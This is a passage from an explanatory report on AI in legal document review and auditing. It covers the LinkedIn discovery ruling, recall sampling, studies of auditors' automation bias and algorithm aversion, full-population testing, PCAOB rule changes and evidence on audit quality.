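She found that the subscribers had objected to filtering in general but had not shown that any particular search string was too narrow. Reviewing everything would also be expensive, since two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the search strings within 21 days and allowed them to return if they could not agree.

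Beeler gave two reasons for refusing to order disclosure of the error figures. First, an earlier order in the case required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR to filter out documents, and she treated the AI tool as a form of TAR. LinkedIn had disclosed this and answered further questions, and she found that its disclosure and answers "more than satisfy" the order (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery*, 2026). Second, she classed the request as *discovery on discovery*, an inquiry into how a party searched for evidence rather than into the facts of the case. Courts generally allow this only if someone identifies a specific deficiency, and the subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

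The ruling has a practical justification, because arguments about search methods can consume time and money without bringing anyone closer to the facts, and federal rules already require a lawyer to certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) welcome the judge's use of the ordinary rules. They argue that the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's approach defensible. However, LinkedIn had told the subscribers only that it was sampling and had not disclosed the results.

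ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party producing the documents has the data needed to measure elusion. This is the objection to the ruling, because the subscribers had to show a specific gap before they could see the error estimates, and those estimates are among the most direct evidence of a gap. They could look for gaps in other ways, such as comparing LinkedIn's documents with another company's, but this works only where another source has a copy.

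The subscribers had little assurance that the review was complete, because LinkedIn chose the tool, arranged the checks and kept the results. Its checks may still have been thorough and its error rate low. The quality check in the Redgrave study shows that this concern applies even when a party acts in good faith. If the opioid documents had come from a real lawsuit, the team could have honestly reported a recall of 100% for a review that missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

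Sharing the results need not be expensive or reveal a lawyer's strategy. A party could disclose how it drew the sample, how many relevant documents it found and the interval for each measure, while keeping its prompts private. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a party can typically be made to produce such a summary if the other side challenges the review. In another case in the same district, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed to share even their prompts, along with their validation results and elusion rates. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a party that wants such information should negotiate for it at the start of a case.

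Judge Peck, now at DLA Piper, and a colleague describe the ruling as the first federal decision to accept the use of generative AI to make final relevance decisions. The ruling does not establish that the AI's decisions were accurate. DLA Piper (2026) notes that none of the subscribers' requests challenged the use of the tool. The order also does not bind other courts.

### What sampling cannot settle

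A recall figure measures agreement with one interpretation of the request. Suppose the request is for documents about the marketing of a drug. The company's expert counts only advertisements and finds 50 relevant documents in the sample. The AI selected 45 of them, so its recall is 90%. The other side also counts sales staff's emails to doctors, which brings the number of relevant documents to 80. If the AI selected none of those emails, its recall is 56%. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which interpretation is right. The parties or the judge must decide that, and reading a few dozen disputed documents together would help the parties see where they disagree.

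Recall also gives every relevant document the same weight, although one email can matter more than thousands of others. If a collection of 100,000 documents contains five emails that could decide the case, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Even if the AI had an 88% chance of finding each one independently, it would find all five only about 53% of the time. Its chance of finding each one could be well below 88% if the people who wrote them used vague words to hide what they were doing. Lawyers can search for such emails by looking closely at particular people and dates, but an overall recall figure is weak evidence that they have found them all.

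The figures also leave out files that people exclude before the review. Keeling and colleagues excluded about 6% of the client's documents because they had no readable text or too little or too much of it, so the recall of 83.9% does not cover them. In a project that Relativity describes, the team put 4,932 such files in a separate queue for people to inspect and gave the AI the other 197,010 documents.

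Search strings can cause a larger loss. If they capture 80% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 88% of those, the combined recall is about 70%. A sample of the documents that the AI reviewed would still show a recall of 88%. To measure the combined figure, the company has to sample the full collection before the search strings filter it. In a case like *Schulte*, reading a few thousand documents from such a sample would cost far less than running the AI on several terabytes of files.

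Even that sample would cover only the material the company collected. The earlier order in *Schulte* excluded text messages unless a party showed good cause to include them, and Judge Beeler found that the subscribers had not. LinkedIn could measure its recall on email and other files precisely and still have no estimate of how many relevant text messages its employees sent.

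## How human auditors respond to AI output

Most of the procedures described above leave the final judgment to a person. For example, an auditor still reads the board minutes that the FRC's tool summarizes, and document review software is measured against an expert's labels. This protects against a tool's mistakes only if the person exercises judgment, and people can fail to do so in two opposite ways.

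*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces two kinds of error. People either follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount sound advice because a machine gave it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines it as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them.

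Telling auditors to trust a tool more may reduce their aversion to it, but it may also increase automation bias. Firms want auditors to accept good output and reject bad output. To test whether auditors do both, an experiment must include both kinds of output, but the main experiments on auditors have included only good output.

### AI evidence about a bank's loan losses

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested how auditors treat AI evidence about a *complex estimate*, which is a figure in the accounts that depends heavily on assumptions. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four accounting firms who had an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor of a fictional bank that had set money aside for loans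 it did not expect to recover.

The audit firm's analysis suggested that the bank had set aside too little and could be overstating its earnings by $28 million. The disagreement was about the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm had consulted three property price indices, while management had used only the two most aggressive, which suggested possible bias. Management did not want to change its figure. Each participant then proposed an adjustment.

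Some participants read that the firm's analysis came from its in-house specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence and the description of its reliability were identical. The researchers also varied how management reached its estimate, but kept the estimate itself the same. In one version, loan officers valued the property using their own judgment and a mix of sources. In the other, management applied market data uniformly.

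| Management's method | Average adjustment, evidence from specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When management used market data, auditors who received evidence from AI proposed adjustments 43% smaller than those of auditors who received the same evidence from people. The AI group would have left about $17 million of the possible overstatement in the accounts, compared with about $8 million for the other group. When management relied on loan officers, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

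The auditors rated management's evidence more highly when it rested on market data, whether AI or a person had produced the audit firm's own analysis. But this higher rating led to smaller adjustments only when the audit firm's analysis came from AI. A client could exploit this by making a biased estimate look systematic, since management still chooses which indices go into the calculation.

The finding has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly identify the source of the evidence or management's method. This is defensible, because people can't respond to something they did not notice, but when everyone is included, the difference in the AI effect between management's methods is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Second, only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so the experiment mostly measured reactions to something new.

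### Aversion as self-protection

Experienced auditors may discount AI advice because it threatens their confidence in their own skills. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Illinois CPA Society, describes two experiments on this idea. The researchers recruited highly experienced auditors through major firms in the Netherlands (Moone, 2026, *Study*, a University of Illinois news article).

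The auditors mostly ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest. Some then wrote about a strong skill and others about a weak one. Next, they assessed the discount rate a client's management had used to estimate the value of an asset. A discount rate converts future cash into today's money, so a small change in it can change the estimate a lot. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

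Auditors who had written about a weak skill gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent. The specialist was challenging the client's aggressive estimate, so these auditors were also more willing to accept it, even though doubting the AI may have felt like professional scepticism.

The other writing task, in which auditors wrote about a strong skill, kept them from discounting the AI-based advice. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did.

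Writing about their skills for a few minutes gives auditors no information about whether a discount rate is too low, so the exercise's effect is hard to explain as reasonable doubt about AI. The exercise might help auditors judge advice on its merits, or it might simply make them more accepting. The experiments can't show which, because the specialist was right in every version. A version in which the AI had misled the specialist would show which. Until someone runs it, a firm has no reason to treat the exercise as protection against AI errors.

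Aversion also depends on what auditors know about the source. In *Tell Me More?*, another experiment on specialists' evidence, auditors given a less detailed explanation of the methods made judgments that suggested algorithm aversion. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford found that users' reliance also depends on how a firm describes an AI system's adaptability (Gies Business, 2025).

### When the output is wrong

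Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias among professionals comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with 40 AI suggestions, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

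Radiologists can trust AI too much in one setting and too little in another. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two can overlap.

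*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to auditing. It gave 813 managers in finance and human resources five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The finance managers checked budgets. Some managers were told that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, while others were told that the same documents had been written by an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or by a human employee called Alex.

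The researchers scored each manager with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The AI tool group averaged 0.48. A manager who found 40% of the errors, and whose flags were right 60% of the time, would get that score. So would a manager who found only about a third of the errors but raised no false alarms, or one who found every error but raised about two false alarms for each real error.

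On average, the label made almost no difference to the score. These managers trusted AI no more than they trusted a human colleague, and they checked the work of both poorly. A firm that worries only about automation bias could miss that its managers also review human work poorly.

The label did affect managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Their score was 0.44 when they believed the drafts came from an AI tool, and about 0.07 lower when they believed an AI employee had written them. In the latter case, they also assigned themselves less of the responsibility for the documents and were more likely to request a further review, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. This result is tentative because only 23% of the surveyed managers worked at such companies, which suggests roughly 60 people in each group. BCG's online summary of *Why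 You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18% drop in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but omits that it applied only to this subgroup.

AI can also fail to help people find errors in others' work. Abel Brodeur and colleagues compared teams that checked research by trying to reproduce it. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage and detected fewer major errors than teams without it.

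### From a written case to a real audit

Commerford's and Peecher's teams ran *vignette experiments*, in which participants read an invented case and say what they would do. This method lets researchers change one detail and hold everything else constant, which nobody can do in a real audit. But the participants could not ask the bank why it had dropped the third index, or call the specialist. Their answers also could not lose investors money, and no partner reviewed them.

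Real auditors face inspections and lawsuits, which should make them more careful than participants in an experiment. They also face deadlines and clients who may resist every adjustment, which could make them less careful. It is therefore unclear which way the absence of these pressures biases experimental results. Commerford and colleagues expect that auditors may grow more willing to use an AI system as they become familiar with it, but less willing after seeing it make a mistake.

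The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Several of the studies it covers found the bias among online workers with no stake in the task. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. The mammogram experiment is a counterexample, because it found the bias among experts doing familiar work.

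Planted errors are also far more common than a firm would tolerate. The mammogram AI was wrong in 30% of cases, and every document that Wiles and colleagues used contained errors. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, an auditor might accept months of correct answers before seeing the first mistake. Detection rates could then be lower than in the experiments.

### Approving the output or redoing part of the work

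An auditor can read a finished answer and approve it, or redo part of the work and compare the results. In *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026) similarly distinguishes *review*, judging whether an output is acceptable, from *verification*, examining the inputs, assumptions and reasoning that produced it. He argues that reviewers under time pressure mostly judge whether an answer is plausible. Language models are good at producing plausible text, so their errors can easily pass this check.

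*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the difference, though its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked financial briefs drafted by another AI and could look up the original figures one line at a time. The researchers varied how many look-ups it could make, with 25 faulty drafts at each level.

| Look-ups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
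| 9 (every line) | 100% |

The model had some skill at choosing where to look, since a single random look-up would have found the faulty line only 15% of the time. It caught nothing without the source. People may choose better or worse than the model, but they also can't recognise a wrong figure that looks reasonable without something to compare it with.

In the experiment, each look-up took 3 minutes, and each missed error meant a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If the reviewer spent the 27 minutes but would personally lose only one of the 10 hours, a full check would be worthwhile for the reviewer only if the chance of an error was above 45%.

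The reviewer in this example may skip the check even without automation bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a formal model in which rational workers check too little when their own costs differ from their employer's. In an experiment with 2,784 people working with AI on an annotation task, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Unlike reminders to stay sceptical, budgeting time for checks and putting the source one click away address these costs.

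Some AI output takes very little effort to recheck. Deloitte had to revise a report for the Australian government, partly written with a language model, after an expert in welfare law noticed errors. The report cited studies that did not exist and misquoted a judge, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. Whether a cited study exists has a definite answer, which anyone with a library catalogue could have looked up.

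For judgment tasks, the closest equivalent is for auditors to decide before seeing the AI's answer. An auditor could read the board minutes and list her concerns, then open the AI summary and compare. Earlier research covered in *Trusting the Tool* found that this order reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, for example when a tool links its conclusion to a single clause.

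*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cautions that deciding before seeing the AI's output may not work as well in professional accounting. Compulsory checks can become a formality, and a person who has written down a wrong answer may become attached to it. Redoing a judgment also produces only a second opinion. If the auditor and the tool disagree about whether a discount rate is reasonable, someone should look again, but the disagreement doesn't show who is right.

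The evidence favours having auditors redo part of the work as a safeguard, although none of these studies directly compared this with simple approval among auditors. A firm could run that comparison itself by planting known errors in a tool's output, asking some auditors to approve the result and others to recheck a sample against the source, and counting the errors each group finds. This would also give the firm a detection rate for its human reviewers, which it cannot get from sign-off records alone.

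### What auditors believe about quality

Surveys measure how well auditors think the tools work. For *Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel surveyed staff at a Big Four firm in Germany about a tool for auditing management reports, in which a company's managers describe its business and prospects. Auditors traditionally work through these reports with a checklist. The tool finds the relevant passages and links them to the legal disclosure requirements, according to the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026). It can also check for calculation errors and mark changes between versions.

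The auditors generally thought the tool made their work more effective and efficient, especially on standardised tasks. They saw less benefit for complex qualitative questions, such as how to judge a strategic statement. Their views varied with their position, experience and involvement in the firm's digital projects. Some worried about relying too much on the tool and losing skills.

This pattern fits the benchmark results, in which models did better on exact checks than on interpretation, but it is based only on the German auditors' opinions. The lawyers in the 1985 search experiment badly overestimated how well their searches worked, and the auditors could be just as wrong about their tool, by overrating or underrating it. To measure the tool's effect, the firm could take management reports with known omissions, randomly assign auditors to work with or without the tool, and count the omissions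 each group finds.

Auditors can see both benefits and risks in AI. In a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, 53% of respondents said AI can help improve audit quality and 88% agreed at least to some degree that it risks undermining professional judgment, so at least 41% must believe both (Accounting Today, *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*).

### Loss of skill

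Auditors can redo work only if they know how to do it. They have traditionally learned by doing routine tasks early in their careers, and those tasks are among the easiest to automate. A firm could therefore have enough competent reviewers today and too few in ten years. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were prepared to respond to this risk with controlled use of AI tools and extra training for early-career auditors. Their study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure whether auditors trained this way judge as well as their predecessors.

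In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments. They predict that handing a task to generative AI lowers auditors' motivation, because they feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and that their judgment is then worse on later work done without AI. The paper reports no results, so it is not yet evidence for either prediction.

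In the first experiment, 120 junior auditors would analyse a bank's loan losses, either by themselves or with a ChatGPT-type tool doing most of the analysis, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, 120 auditors with more seniority would do the same task and then judge a different client's loan-loss estimate. The second client's case contains obvious problems and deeper ones that an auditor can find only by connecting several pieces of information. The software would record how long each person spends on each piece of information.

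Before the second case, half the auditors would rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, an exercise meant to restore motivation. If low motivation is what harms judgment, the exercise should help the auditors who used AI more than those who worked by hand. This comparison helps separate the effect of motivation from that of practice, because the auditors who worked by hand will also have had more practice with loan losses, which alone could make them better at the second case.

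The second experiment would have only 30 auditors in each of its four groups. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Finding no difference would therefore not rule out a moderate loss of judgment. Each session would also last 30 to 45 minutes, far too short to show what happens to auditors who have let a tool analyse loan losses for five years.

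## Full-population testing and audit quality in practice

Experiments with invented cases can't show whether technology has made real audits better. The evidence from real audits mostly concerns tools older than language models, especially software that analyses a company's accounting data. Such software allows *full-population testing*, in which the auditor tests every transaction instead of a sample.

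### Matching every purchase

A purchase ledger records what a company owes its suppliers and what it has paid them. A purchase of goods normally produces an order from the company, a receipt from the warehouse and an invoice from the supplier. For each invoice in the ledger, a program looks up the other two records and compares the supplier, quantity and price. It lists every mismatch as an exception for the auditor to investigate.

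Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $80 each. The warehouse records 90 chairs, but the supplier bills for 100, so a program that compares the two records flags an $800 difference. A person then has to find out why. The other ten chairs may have arrived a week later, or the supplier may have sent a credit note. If neither happened, the ledger shows a debt that the company doesn't owe.

Full-population testing is most useful for finding rare errors. If 100 of a company's 500,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 200 has about a 4% chance of including any of them. Auditors can improve the odds by picking large or unusual invoices, but only if those invoices are more likely to be wrong.

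Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, compared the two approaches on purchase transactions and found that full-population testing identified problematic transactions more effectively and more efficiently. The greater effectiveness is unsurprising, because a test of every item covers any sample an auditor might have drawn. The efficiency result is more informative, because efficiency depends on how many exceptions the auditor has to investigate. The advantage might be smaller at a company with messier records, which would produce more exceptions.

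Full-population testing also covers only *recorded* transactions. If an employee leaves an invoice in a drawer, the ledger has no entry for the program to test. The match also passes if someone has forged all three records.

### How false alarms add up

Most of the effort in full-population testing goes into investigating the items it flags. Suppose the test catches 95 of the 100 wrong invoices among the same 500,000. The table shows how the investigation time depends on the share of correct invoices the test also flags, assuming each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate.

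| Correct invoices flagged | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are real errors | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,999 | 5,094 | 2% | 1,274 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 595 | 16% | 149 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 145 | 66% | 36 |

A test that wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices would create about 32 weeks of full-time work for one person, and only one flag in 54 would be a real error. An auditor who has cleared 50 false alarms in a row may well clear a real error by mistake.

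The program can raise these false alarms even when it applies its rule correctly. For example, a partial delivery causes a mismatch even if the company has recorded it correctly. The rule tests only whether the records match, while the auditor needs to know whether the accounts are wrong.

Auditors can reduce the number of exceptions by allowing a tolerance, such as ignoring price differences below 2%. However, a supplier could then add 1.9% to 1,000 invoices of $10,000 each and collect an extra $190,000 without causing an exception. A second test that totals small differences by supplier would catch this, but only if an auditor thinks to include it.

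Similar problems arise with *journal entries*, the individual records in a company's general ledger, which combines all its accounts. Auditors run standard tests on these entries to look for signs of error or fraud. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues note in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* that these tests often produce very long lists. They built an artificial ledger of 51,076 transactions for a company that sells garden tools and planted 573 anomalies in it. One of their four tests lists the 1,000 largest postings. That list includes 20 planted anomalies of the kind the test is meant to find, so an auditor would read about 50 entries for each one.

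One proposed way to shorten the list of flagged entries is to keep only those that both a standard test and a machine learning model flag. However, this loses any anomaly that either method misses. If each method independently caught 80% of the anomalies, the shortened list would contain only 64% of them. A second proposed remedy is to give the test results to the model as extra information, which in principle avoids that loss.

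### A broken rule and an unusual entry

Every rule in a standard test comes from someone who expected a particular problem. For example, auditors often filter for entries made at weekends because they associate these with fraud. They can also give each filter a weight and score an entry's suspiciousness by adding up the weights of the filters it matches. An entry that matches no filter scores zero, however strange it is in other ways.

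Wei, Cho and colleagues, in *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, looked for strange entries without telling the software what to look for. They used three methods:

- To find unusual transactions, the software measures how closely similar entries surround each one. An entry in a sparse area gets a high score, even if it is not far from a large group.
- To find unusual accounts, it calculates *z* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*, where *x* is the account's balance, *μ* is the average balance and *σ* is the standard deviation. A *z* of 4 means the balance is four standard deviations above average.
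- To find unusual combinations, it groups entries by categories such as the user and the account, then picks out the smallest groups.

The third method can find an entry whose details are each ordinary but rarely occur together. For example, a payroll clerk may post hundreds of entries a month, and the account for vehicle costs may receive hundreds too, but the clerk may never have posted to that account before. A filter on the clerk or the account alone would not flag the clerk's first entry there.

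Wei and colleagues tested the methods on a real ledger with help from one of the world's largest audit firms. The firm's auditors rated the risk of each outlier as low, medium or high, and they rated some outliers higher than their suspicion scores implied. This suggests that the software found risks the rules had missed, but the auditors were given the entries as outliers, which may have made them more suspicious. The researchers also planted errors in an artificial ledger by changing the relationships between values while keeping each value within its normal range. The methods performed well at finding these errors, which rules about single values would probably miss.

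Someone still has to find out whether an outlier is an error, as with the anomalies in the simulation by Kogan and colleagues. This can be harder than following up a broken rule, because an outlier may depend on a dozen details at once and the software may be unable to explain it in a way a person can understand.

### The US rules on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB amended its standards because its inspectors had found auditors mishandling both the data they put into such tests and the items the tests flagged. It explains the amendments in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The amendments are only now taking effect. For companies that use the calendar year, they first apply to the audit of 2026, which auditors will finish in 2027.

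The auditor must understand where outside information came from and how the company received, stored and changed it. She must also test the information for changes or test the controls over it. To test for changes, she could compare a customer's order in the company's system with the order the customer sent. Converting a date from the European to the American format does not make the evidence less reliable, but altering an amount or deleting a record does. In a three-way match, these requirements apply to the supplier's invoice, while the purchase order and goods receipt fall under the older rule on information the company produced.

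The PCAOB recognises that a test of a whole population may flag "dozens or even hundreds of items". The auditor must determine whether these items, separately or together, point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. It may be reasonable to investigate items as a group if they share a cause. In the PCAOB's example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved, which both the contracts and the accounts allow for. Grouping unrelated differences may not be reasonable.

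Several commenters asked whether auditors could investigate only a sample of the flagged items. The PCAOB did not prescribe an answer and requires only that the auditor obtain enough evidence. An auditor could perhaps clear thousands of part deliveries among the 5,094 flags with one well-designed test. But she could not check 50 flags at random, find them harmless and ignore the rest, because only 95 of the flags were real errors and a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 39% of the time.

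Others asked whether a test that flags nothing is sufficient evidence, and the PCAOB again declined to give a general answer. An auditor who matches every invoice to a shipment using the company's own data may still have to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments, because those came from outside the company. An auditor who uses software to select particular items must also consider whether the remaining items could contain a material misstatement, and test them if there is a reasonable possibility that they do.

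An auditor may use the same analysis to decide where the risks are and to test the accounts, but only if it achieves both objectives. For example, the analysis might show how much a company pays new suppliers, which helps the auditor find risks, and match the company's orders to invoices and payments, which tests the accounts.

The amendments do not require auditors to use technology. They set no maximum error rate and do not address matters specific to AI. An auditor who uses a language model to read invoices must still have reliable evidence, but the amendments don't specify how to measure the model's mistakes.

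### AI staff and later audit errors

Researchers outside the firms rarely know which tools an auditor used on a given audit, so they have used hiring as a proxy. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, studied 648 US audit offices from 2011 to 2019. They identified AI employees from keywords in job titles and descriptions, using a method from an earlier study of 36 large US audit firms.

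That earlier study looked at *restatements*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. When an audit firm's share of AI staff had grown by one standard deviation more over three years, its clients' likelihood of a restatement was 5% lower, and their likelihood of a material restatement was 1.4% lower. The form of the regression suggests that these are percentage points. If so, each reduction would be more than a third of the usual rate, since about 14% of clients restated their accounts and about 3% did so materially.

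One standard deviation was only 0.07% of the workforce, or seven AI employees per 10,000 staff. Such a small group could have a large effect if it built tools that the whole firm used, and audit partners told the researchers that AI development was highly centralised. But firms that hired AI employees may also have been well run and improving in other ways. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for client characteristics and growth in software and data analysis staff, though better training or stricter supervision could still explain part of it.

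Because restatements record only the mistakes that someone discovers, they would also fall if auditors became worse at noticing old ones.

Law and Shen tracked audit offices before and after they hired their first AI employee and compared them with offices that had none. They counted errors in two kinds of opinion. A *going-concern* opinion warns of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. They counted an error if a company received the warning but did not enter bankruptcy within 12 months, or entered bankruptcy without a warning. An *internal control* opinion covers a company's safeguards against accounting errors. They counted an error if the auditor gave a clean opinion to a company that a statistical model placed among the 1% most likely to have a serious weakness.

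| Outcome for clients of offices with AI staff | Change in percentage points | Significant at |
|---|---|---|
| All going-concern errors | −0.6 | 10% level |
| Warning but no bankruptcy | −0.6 | 5% level |
| Bankruptcy but no warning | 0.0 | Not significant |
| Internal control opinion errors | −0.5 | 10% level |
| All restatements | +0.7 | Not significant |
| Most serious restatements | −1.2 | 10% level |

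Going-concern errors fell by a third relative to their average rate of 1.8%, and internal control errors fell by 62.5% relative to their average rate of 0.8%. The evidence for these declines is fairly weak because, at the 10% significance level, chance alone would produce an apparent effect in about one of every ten tests where no effect exists.

The improvement in going-concern opinions came entirely from fewer warnings about companies that survived. Offices with AI staff were no better at warning of actual bankruptcies, which arguably matters more to a lender or shareholder. A warning may also have been justified even if the company survived, since it could have prompted the owners to put in more money.

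The internal control result has a different limitation, because its reference answer is a model's prediction and not a control weakness that anyone found. The model could wrongly predict a weakness at a company whose auditor had good reasons for a clean opinion. The estimated fall in SEC investigations linked to restatements was 125% of the average rate, which is clearly imprecise because no rate can fall by more than 100%.

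The two studies also differ on restatements and jobs. The earlier one found fewer restatements overall, while Law and Shen found a decrease only in the most serious ones. The earlier study linked growth in AI staff to a 7.1% fall in accounting employees after four years, but Law and Shen found 4.3% more auditors at offices that had hired AI staff. Both studies identified AI employees in the same way, so the differences probably come from how they made the comparisons.

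Both datasets end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The AI in these firms was mostly machine learning used to find patterns and anomalies, so the results are poor evidence about how language models affect audits.

### EY's inspection results

More recent evidence comes from the PCAOB, whose inspectors review parts of selected audits and record a Part I.A deficiency when the auditor had too little evidence to support an opinion. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), EY's US firm had such deficiencies in 18 of the 64 audits inspected in 2024 (28%) and three of the 64 inspected in 2025 (5%).

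CFO Dive reports that EY called the improvement the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including more use of AI. The programme began in 2024, and most of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2025 were for fiscal years ending in 2024, so the technology had little time to take effect. Richard Jackson, the chief technology officer of EY's Americas audit practice, told CFO Dive that the result does not reflect generative or agentic AI, so any technology that contributed was of an older kind.

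EY made other changes in the same period. According to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025), it had dropped some audit clients, standardised its procedures and given central teams the difficult accounting for mergers and for assets that have lost value. It also did more than two thirds of its work before a client's year ended, and spent more on training and on pay for junior staff. Dropping the hardest clients to audit could lower the deficiency rate even if the remaining audits did not improve.

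The other large firms improved too, as Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for Deloitte, PwC and KPMG fell from 17% to 9%. If EY's rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 15% in 2025. Factors common to all four firms could therefore account for a little over half of EY's improvement. One such factor might be technology, since all four have invested heavily in it, but another might be the regulator they share.

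George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel for 12 years, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he points out that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The board dated all four of the previous year's Big Four inspection reports the same day, but dated the latest ones between May 21 and July 22, with EY's last. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer thinks some may have had findings removed, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. A successful challenge could explain the dates, but so could an unsuccessful one or an ordinary delay.

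Luck is a less plausible explanation. Kramer puts the odds of chance producing EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, but that calculation assumes the two years' audits were comparable, and the PCAOB warns that they may not be. Each year it inspected 64 EY audits, choosing 48 because of their risks, 12 at random and four for a team that examines special topics. The number with serious deficiencies fell from 17 to three among the 48 chosen for risk, and from one to zero among the other 16. Almost all the improvement therefore came from audits that inspectors chose by judgment, and a change in which audits or topics they considered risky could have contributed to it.

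The deficiency rate also measures how often auditors gathered too little evidence, and a company's accounts can be accurate even when that happens. The details are consistent with EY having improved how it handles data. In 2024, ten of its audits had deficiencies in identifying or testing controls over the data and reports that clients used in their own checks, compared with one in 2025. Better software could explain the drop, but so could training or a clearer checklist.

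It may become harder to tell whether newer AI improves audit quality. The PCAOB plans to focus its inspections on each firm's overall quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If it does, deficiency rates from before and after generative AI may not be comparable.

### What the firms themselves measure

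Audit firms could separate these explanations better than outsiders can, because they know which teams used which tools. But the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covered the six largest UK firms, including EY's, found "no formal monitoring" in 2024 to quantify how automated tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. They told the FRC that they wanted to develop monitoring of the tools' effect on quality, so some may have done so since.

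All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. Such a test might show that a matching program correctly lists every invoice without an order, but not whether auditors investigate the list properly or would have found the same errors without the program. The firms relied on each audit team to check that the data going into a tool were complete and accurate, and some firms' test documents did not state this requirement explicitly. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in those documents, while others put them in training and guidance.

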